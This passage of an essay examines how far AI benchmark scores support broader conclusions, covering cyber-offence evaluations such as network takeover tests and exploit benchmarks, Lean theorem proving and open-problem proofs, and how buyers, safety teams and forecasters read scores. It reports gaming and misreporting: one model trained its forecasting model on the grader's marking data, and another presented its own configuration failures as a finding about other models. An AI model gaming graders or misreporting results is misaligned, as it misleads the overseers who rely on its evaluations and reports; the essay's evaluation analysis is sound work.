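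Graders checked the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They also had similar scores on the ECI, a general index (166 and 169), so the index was a good guide to how these two compared.

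The general score was a much worse guide a month later. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same score on the ECI and were three points apart on Artificial Analysis's index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

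If the gap is real, the index doesn't measure something that matters at Epoch AI. But chance can strongly affect the result of a test with only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A model that gets only one attempt may also be lucky or unlucky.

The percentages are hard to interpret too, because some requirements are much easier to meet than others. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet many smaller requirements and still be useless. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That makes sense when looking for work that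 models can't yet do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch AI's work they can handle.

The gap also doesn't show that a specialised benchmark would have predicted it. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for some subjects, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software. (Both models' figures later rose.) A company hiring a model to write software might reasonably have preferred Fable 5.1 for that reason. But the two models tied on Epoch AI's own work in October, so the software index would not have predicted that result any better than the general index.

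Other samples of real work can also favour a different model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An employer would have to decide which set of tasks is more like its own work.

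To test properly whether a specialised benchmark improves on predictions from the general index (its incremental validity), someone would need to grade real work by many more models. Six models are far too few, because two sets of random numbers used as predictors would, on average, explain 40% of the variance in their results.

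## Cyber-offence and theorem proving under both readings

Epoch AI needed human graders to decide whether a model's report was good enough. Success is easier to recognise in hacking and mathematics, because a model has either taken over a test network or it hasn't, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Scores in these two fields are therefore clear evidence of how well a model does the tasks, but it is less clear what they show about its general capability.

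### What models can do to a test network

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The institute, a British government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. One kind of test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

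These exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

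A high score on single exercises is a poor guide to success at such a long sequence. Suppose a model has the same chance of succeeding at every step and can't recover from a failure. It would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time if that chance were 95%, and 72% of the time if it were 99%. So a model that solves almost every exercise may still fail on most networks, and a small gain in reliability may then make it succeed on most of them. Unfinished attempts also matter, because Mythos Preview's seven must have averaged about 18 steps, and a real intruder who got that far might already have stolen something.

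Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The earlier version had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure such improvements precisely. If both versions had a 45% chance of solving The Last Ones on each attempt, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

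By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had a harder network, Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take the network over, whereas both Astra models succeeded in all their completed runs. The lack of a planted way in makes the test more realistic, because companies don't design their networks to be broken into.

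Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, and another 100 there would still not show how the model does on other networks. The institute would need to test it on a varied sample of networks to find that out.

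Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. It notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute's earlier networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering security alerts, so the task differed from that of an intruder who has to stay unnoticed.

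The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That makes sense for measuring what the models can do, because a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The institute would have to leave the safeguards on to measure what a member of the public could do with the models.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In April, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

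Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. It mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Real damage may therefore depend less on the best model's benchmark score than on which tools a mediocre attacker can get cheaply.

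### Where the skills came from

A believer in the latent reading could cite how Mythos Preview became good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills. They describe the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

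If that is right, a developer can make a model much better at hacking just by making it a better programmer for ordinary customers. Rising scores on general tests would then give some warning of rising cyber skills, even before anyone has run a cyber test.

The statement is important evidence because the people who made it know how Anthropic trained the model. But it is a developer's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check it. A model can also learn a lot about security without explicit training in attacks, since its training text may include security research and its coding exercises may include repairing flaws. The statement lists three improvements, so it is at least as consistent with a set of overlapping skills as with a single general capability. Experiments like those that trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects could help. A developer could train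 two copies of a model on code, leave everything about security out of one copy's training, and compare how well they hack.

Carlini and colleagues do rule out one simpler explanation, that the model had memorised the answers. Benchmarks often use publicly known flaws, which may appear in a model's training data. The researchers therefore had Mythos Preview search for unreported flaws. It found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model can't have memorised that flaw, although its training data may have included many similar ones.

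Such discoveries are hard to turn into a success rate. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. As Carlini and colleagues say, the lower figure only makes sense in hindsight.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Carlini and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but very bad at exploiting them. It turned the flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment with it.

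*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws, which shows that a flaw is real but not that an attacker could do harm with it. Mythos Preview also gained full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did in two cases with proprietary software around it. A benchmark that tested only whether models could trigger the flaws would have made these models look much more alike.

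These results don't show that finding and exploiting are separate *abilities*. Exploiting may just be harder. In the formula behind the ECI, suppose that finding flaws has a difficulty of 0 and exploiting them a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. Three models with different amounts of a single capability would then get these scores:

| Capability | Finding flaws | Exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
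| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The model with a capability of 0 resembles Opus 4.6, which could find flaws but not exploit them, even though only one ability is involved. Evidence for two abilities would require two models, one better at finding flaws and the other better at exploiting them.

Even if a single ability underlies both finding and exploiting flaws, a tester needs separate evidence about each. The last two models in the table find flaws almost equally well, but one exploits 50% of them and the other 88%.

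Testers also have to decide what counts as success. ExploitGym, which Cheng and colleagues also describe, gives models 898 known flaws and asks them to use each one to take control of the affected program. Mythos Preview did this 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including the times a model got in through a different flaw, the totals are 226 and 36. The stricter count is better for measuring skill at a defined exercise, because every model faces the same problem. A company worried about intruders would prefer the higher count, because it doesn't matter which flaw an intruder uses.

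### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. For example, it scored 36.7% on a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, compared with Mythos Preview's 29.2%.

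Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 became clear only when researchers released harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some people had argued that it was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the earlier benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models.

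The 7-month lead is mostly in exploiting flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure that. They cover web applications, browser software, blockchain contracts and simulated networks. Only one benchmark is explicitly about defence, so a model that became much better at detecting intruders would hardly move up the index.

The benchmarks also count success differently. Some give the model one attempt at each item, while OpenAI's simulated networks count as solved if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would succeed at least once in 16 about 81% of the time. The index can treat a benchmark that allows more attempts as an easier one, so the difference doesn't spoil the comparison between models. In practice, though, the 81% applies to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 10% to one who would be exposed by a failed attempt.

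Epoch AI had no suitable public benchmark for finding flaws, because the best models already score close to the maximum on existing ones. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded publicly. This was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

This looks like strong evidence of a jump, but Anthropic had also given those companies up to $100 million of free use, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. According to the security start-up AISLE, even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. That isn't conclusive either, since recognising a flaw can be easier than finding it in a large program.

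The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, found Mythos Preview much less impressive. After they had already checked their code with several AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result may also mean that curl had few flaws left for any model to find.

A fairer comparison would have several models search the same code on the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came close by running models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two least serious kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, the most serious category, which Opus 4.6 never did. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the jump was clear in exploiting flaws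 and less certain in finding them.

### Is the jump specific to hacking?

The cyber index can't show whether Mythos Preview is especially good at hacking or just better overall. To find out, we would have to compare its leads on the cyber and general indexes. If Mythos Preview were also about 7 months ahead of the general trend, its cyber skills would need no special explanation, as Anthropic's statement implies. If it were only 1 month ahead of that trend, the rest of its cyber lead would need a more specific explanation, such as security training or a skill that matters more in hacking than elsewhere.

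The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the general ECI, so a 7-month lead on that index would be about 8 points. The index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so agreement between the general and cyber leads wouldn't be circular. But the cyber lead could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, so even a general lead of 4 months wouldn't be clearly different. Epoch AI would need to calculate an interval for the gap between the two leads. It could then repeat the comparison for other models to check whether those ahead of the general trend are usually ahead of the cyber trend by about as much.

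Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a large jump on many benchmarks, which suggests that at least part of the lead was general. The AI Security Institute calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, which allows a rough comparison with software engineering. The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. The institute adds that this applies only to tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite", the same condition that someone who thinks benchmarks measure specific tasks would attach.

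In February 2026 the institute estimated that the best models' cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. Leaving out any one model gave cyber estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two rates may well be the same. We would expect equal rates if both kinds of task depended on the same ability, but also if developers worked equally hard on both.

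Mythos Preview then scored far above the cyber trend. Adding it to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which suggests that the jump was larger in hacking. This is weak evidence, though, because one more model seldom changes a trend much. Mythos Preview's true cyber horizon is also very uncertain, because the institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time.

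### Proofs that a computer can check

Theorem proving has no opponent, and what counts as success is much clearer than in cyber-offence. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in full. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. We tell Lean that a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The theorem then states that if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = t + t for some number t. The proof supplies t = r + s and shows by the rules of arithmetic that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s). If we supplied t = r instead, Lean would reject the proof, even if our explanation sounded convincing.

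Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, which don't include negatives, so a theorem that involves subtraction may differ from the one in a textbook. If someone accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept any conclusion about that number, because no such number exists. People still have to read the definitions and the statement, but they don't have to check every line of the proof.

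Lean removes most of the error from marking, but a score still depends on which theorems the test contains. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model it built to write Lean proofs. The model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which consists largely of school competition problems, but only 49 of 658 problems, or 7%, in PutnamBench, which comes from a hard competition for university students.

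### Proofs of open problems

A proof of a competition problem is mainly useful as evidence about the prover, because people already know how to solve the problem. A proof of an open problem is valuable in itself, because mathematicians learn something new even if the model that found it can do nothing else.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The researcher Sophie Huiberts described the conjecture in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. It concerns walks along the edges of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, for example, one can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps, each along one edge. According to the conjecture, the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of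 the number of faces and dimensions.

This matters because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, moves along the edges of such a shape. The disproof implies that on some shapes even the shortest route can be very long, so no rule for choosing edges can guarantee a short route from every starting corner. Lean verified the disproof, so confidence in it doesn't depend on how reliable the model usually is.

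Earlier that month the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers. A quantum algorithm can sometimes answer a yes-or-no question about its input with far fewer reads of the input bits than an ordinary algorithm needs. The probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree at most twice the number of reads. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on that value.

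An ordinary algorithm can use this by reading an influential bit, which leaves a simpler polynomial, and repeating the process until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then estimate the polynomial's value without reading the rest of the input. So on most inputs, a quantum computer can't do the same with exponentially fewer reads than the ordinary algorithm.

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), an article in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had passed Lean and that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

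Both results have the same advantage as an unreported software flaw, since the model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had. They also share its weakness, because we know about the successes but not how many other problems the companies tried. A system that solves one of two open problems is far better at mathematics than a system that solves one of 500, but the published proof would be the same.

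Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a better basis for a success rate because its list of problems is public before a model solves them, so the unsolved ones remain visible too. It consists of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Any solution is useful to mathematicians. The need for automatic checking favours problems that ask for a particular object or method, and excludes many for which the answer would be a long argument or a new theory. A model's success rate on the list is therefore not an estimate of its success rate in mathematical research as a whole.

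### Specialised provers and general-purpose models

What a proof implies about a system's other abilities depends on what kind of system it is. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some of the solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem. A year later an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached the gold-medal standard, working from the ordinary text of the problems and within the competition's time limit of four and a half hours per session.

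General-purpose models have since done well in Lean too. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connected Claude Opus 4.5 to tools for working in Lean, without training it further as a prover. The resulting agent proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, matching AxiomProver, a system built specifically for mathematics. Specialised systems have also improved. By the end of 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 could prove 88% of the problems in PutnamBench, up from 7% for DeepSeek's prover earlier that year.

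A specialised prover's score is good evidence that it can prove similar theorems, but almost no evidence of how well it would do legal work or customer service. AlphaProof couldn't attempt either, and the same is true of AlphaGo and the short program that took IQ tests.

The correlations between benchmarks do not contradict this, because researchers measured them among general-purpose models. Among those models, the ones that are good at mathematics are usually good at other subjects. In the earlier example with four benchmarks, mathematics and law correlated at 0.48, so we would expect a general-purpose model that is 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics to be about 1 standard deviation above average in law. The same prediction would be absurd for AlphaProof, which belongs to a different population, in which nobody has found such a correlation.

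Even for a general-purpose model, that prediction is rough. With a correlation of 0.48, the model's law score would have a 95% chance of falling between 0.8 standard deviations below average and 2.7 above it. If the developer trained the model heavily on mathematics, its mathematics score would be a poorer guide to its other abilities. That score is still more informative than AlphaProof's, because the same model also reads contracts and writes software, and some of what it uses for proofs may help with those tasks.

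A general-purpose model's results also depend on how people use it. Physical Superintelligence ran Anthropic's model inside its own research system for days, so the proof is evidence about the model, the system and the computing time together. Finding out how much the model contributed would require running a different model in the same system, or the same model in a simpler system.

### What would extend each result

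The following table sets out what we can infer from the main results and what we would need to go further:

| Result | What it supports | A broader conclusion | Evidence needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: 73% on expert hacking exercises | It can usually solve similar exercises | It can carry out long attacks | Results on many complete networks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 on Zero Energy | It can reliably take over this undefended network | It can take over well-defended companies | Tests on varied networks with active defenders |
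| Mythos Preview: 7 months ahead on the cyber index | It has a lead mainly in exploiting flaws | It has a similar lead in finding them | Searches of the same code by several models on equal budgets |
| A specialised prover's high score in Lean | It can prove similar theorems | It is good at other kinds of work | Tests of that work |
| A general-purpose model's high score in Lean | It can prove similar theorems | It is also strong in science or law | Correlations among similar models, and training experiments |
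| An AI proof of an open problem | The theorem is true, and the system can find such a proof at least once | The system often solves open problems | A success rate on a list fixed in advance |

Test results carry over to real use more easily in mathematics than in hacking. A proof that passes Lean on a researcher's laptop is just as valid in a journal, and no one is trying to make it fail. An attack that succeeds in a simulation may not work on a company's network, where the software is different and the defenders can respond. Claims about real attacks therefore need more evidence, even under the task reading.

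Cyber scores may, however, be the better sign of other abilities. A long attack requires a model to plan, write code, use unfamiliar tools and recover from mistakes, all of which also matter in ordinary office work. But nobody has shown this with data. One test would be to take general-purpose models of similar overall ability from the same few months and check whether their cyber scores or their proof scores better predict their results on graded office work.

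## What each reading allows a user to conclude

Few people who use benchmark scores can wait for that kind of research. A company has to choose a model this month, and a developer has to decide whether a new model is safe to release. How they should read a score depends on the decision and on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo separates two uses of the same score. A researcher can use a benchmark as a compass, to find out whether a change has made a model better. A regulator may want a certificate, which is evidence that a model is good enough to rely on. The first use only requires the score to show correctly whether the model improved, while the second depends on the level of performance.

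Koyejo's main evidence is the ImageNet retest, in which scores fell on new pictures but the models kept almost the same order. Suppose a hospital requires 75% accuracy, and two models score 80% and 76% on the old pictures. If both lose 12 points on new ones, they score 68% and 64%. A researcher who preferred the first model would still be right, but a hospital that approved either one would be using a model that falls short of its requirement.

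The retest shows only that rankings can hold on a new and somewhat harder set of pictures. Koyejo points out that they may not hold if some developers train more heavily than others on the benchmark's kind of task. Anyone who relies on a ranking therefore needs evidence that it holds under the changes they expect.

The two uses also differ in who suffers from a mistake. A researcher who relies on a misleading benchmark to guide their work loses a training run, while wrongly certifying a medical model can harm patients who had no say in the matter. Unlike companies, regulators often can't try a model on a small scale before relying on it, and developers will train their models towards whatever score the rules require.

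### A buyer with one job to fill

A buyer who needs a model for one job should treat scores as evidence about the tasks tested. A general index is useful for cutting twenty models down to three, because models that are much better overall are usually better at most things. Choosing among those three requires a trial on the buyer's own work.

Suppose an insurer gives two models the same 100 claims. Model A handles 80 correctly and model B handles 72. Both succeed on 66, A alone on 14 and B alone on 6. Only the 20 claims on which they differ help rank them, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points. If B costs half as much, the insurer could reasonably choose B.

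A ranking is enough if the insurer will use one of the two models anyway. If the insurer is deciding whether to stop checking claims by hand, it needs to know whether 80% accuracy is good enough and how much the mistakes on the other 20% of claims would cost.

### A safety team with a danger threshold

A safety team needs to know how well a model does the dangerous task itself, but often it can't test that directly. It can instead test an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If the model fails the easier task despite serious attempts to get it to succeed, the team can conclude that it can't do the dangerous one. Success on the easier task tells the team much less. The inference from failure needs only one assumption about how the tasks are related, that nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the easier one.

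Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks in this way, to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the thresholds. In one task, it sped up language model training about 52 times. A fourfold speedup would have matched four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic accepted that the tasks could no longer show that its models lacked this ability, and it had stopped relying on them for this decision by July, when it released Claude Opus 5.

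Anthropic had to turn to other evidence to judge whether its models could replace its research staff. When it surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also built a test called CoBench from real problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored below that.

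CoBench is much closer to the real job than the earlier tasks, so a low score is better evidence that the model can't do the job. But the 85% is still a judgement, and the test is not a precise guide to usefulness. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

Even a direct test of a dangerous skill can support only a narrow conclusion. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser as starting points and ran it five times on each. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws. The 250 runs are therefore good evidence that the model can exploit those two flaws, but little evidence of how many others it could exploit.

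People can also disagree about the threshold after seeing the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

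If a new model scores far above earlier ones on a general index, a safety team should test its dangerous skills before it goes into wide use. An ordinary general score doesn't justify skipping those tests, because a model can still be unusually good at one dangerous skill.

### A forecaster who tracks progress

Someone comparing models released years apart almost has to use the latent reading, because few tests stay useful that long. A forecaster needs evidence that the latent scale predicts results that weren't used to build it, preferably for models released later. If the forecast is about real work, the forecaster also needs to check the link between the scale and that work.

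Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made such a check by comparing time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is about five doublings, so even if the reported horizons doubled every 4.2 months, the rate METR's data implied for software tasks, they would take nearly two years to reach the extrapolated ones.

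Part of the gap may come from differences in how the companies and METR define a task and count a success, but the gap is far too large for a forecaster to ignore. METR itself has warned against applying its time horizons to every kind of work. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also noted that on SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed.

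### A researcher who compares methods

A researcher comparing two training methods mostly needs to know which is better, and the right reading depends on the claim. To test whether one method produces better Lean proofs, a new set of theorems is enough. To test whether it improves reasoning, the researcher should start from the same base model, use the same amount of computing, and give both versions equal practice with the test's format. The test should also include subjects that neither method trained on. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, a researcher who looked only at mathematics would have missed that supervised fine-tuning made performance worse in other areas.

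Proposing a new reasoning benchmark requires different evidence. Zhu's two tests, one for a separate factor and one for better predictions, are a reasonable start, along with a check against results outside the benchmarks.

### Training on the task

Events that change a benchmark score can matter to one user and not to another. For example, *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen a model's measured time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. It points out that METR had only six samples of tasks that take people between two and four hours, and that most were capture-the-flag exercises.

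If the training worked, a company that wants to find holes in its network would get a better model, and a safety team should worry about a real increase in hacking skill. But the same gain would mislead a forecaster who treats the time horizon as a measure of general software ability.

METR had a similar doubt about Mythos 5.1's result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly. According to METR's findings, which Anthropic quotes, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but METR thought it plausible that the models had trained on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on two tests that required more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument. Someone who wants small models trained faster can rely on the speedrun result, but the other two results are better evidence of whether AI can take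 over AI research.

### Leaked answers

Leaked answers make a score misleading under either reading, because the model may be recalling a solution it could not have worked out itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, have public solutions. METR took 97 of its 170 tasks from HCAST, though it is unclear how many of those are among the 34%.

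Suppose a model could solve half the tasks in a set from scratch and has memorised the answers to 34% of them. It would score 34% plus half of the remaining 66%, or 67%. This score overstates both how well the model would do on new tasks of the same kind and any general ability inferred from it. Models may still be ranked correctly if they have all memorised the same answers, but outsiders seldom know whether they have.

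A memorised solution can still be dangerous. If a model has memorised a working attack on a known flaw, it can use that attack on any company that hasn't fixed the flaw, even though its benchmark score is a poor estimate of its skill at finding new attacks.

Models can also find the answers during the test. In a forecasting exercise, Anthropic found Mythos Preview training its forecasting model on the data the grader would use to mark it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

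### Saturation

Understanding AI uses MMLU to show what usually happens to a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. The remaining gap is too small to rank the best models, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores.

A test that every model passes is less useful under the latent reading, but under the task reading it is still evidence of what the models can do. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic reasonably considers the benchmark no longer informative about leading models. But a safety team can still conclude that the model can solve exercises of this kind, however it performs on harder tests.

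The loss matters more when nobody has a harder test ready. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Can a general score show how much better a model is?

A ranking alone can't show whether progress is speeding up. That requires a scale on which a five-point gain always means the same increase in capability, as a five-degree rise on a thermometer always means the same increase in temperature. Critics of AI capability scales give two reasons for thinking that nobody has shown these scales work this way.

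The size of a unit on the ECI depends on the logistic curve in its formula. If the slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Statisticians use this curve by convention. Nobody has measured capability another way and found that it follows the curve. IQ has the same problem, since test makers fix the scale by convention and can't show that going from 85 to 100 is as large a gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

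The choice of unit greatly affects how large a gain looks. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so going from 4 to 8 minutes is the same gain on the index as going from 4 to 8 hours. Measured in time, the second gain is 60 times as large, and a model that doubles the previous version's horizon adds as much as all earlier progress since the first computers. That seems odd, which is a good reason not to treat hours as units of capability, but it doesn't make ECI points the right units either.

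The second reason is that people design new tests around what current models can do. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, and that most other benchmark makers do the same.

Suppose capability rises by one unit every six months. Each unit raises the log-odds of success by 1 on an old benchmark with a wide range of difficulty, and by 2 on a newer one whose items are all about equally hard. Someone who assumed both benchmarks had the same slope would wrongly conclude that the rate of progress had doubled when the newer one came into use.

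The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which avoids the crudest version of this mistake. But it has to estimate the slopes from models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If new benchmarks follow a different curve, a change in the benchmarks can show up in the index as a change in the models.

The subjects of the tests can change as well. If benchmark makers add mostly mathematics and coding tests just as developers get better at training models in those subjects, the scale shifts towards what new models do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The trend was best described by giving reasoning models their own straight line, with a one-off jump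 and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have worked hardest.

A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI says developers have not concentrated on this setting. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures share subjects and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three separate measures would normally be.

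### Anthropic's search for acceleration

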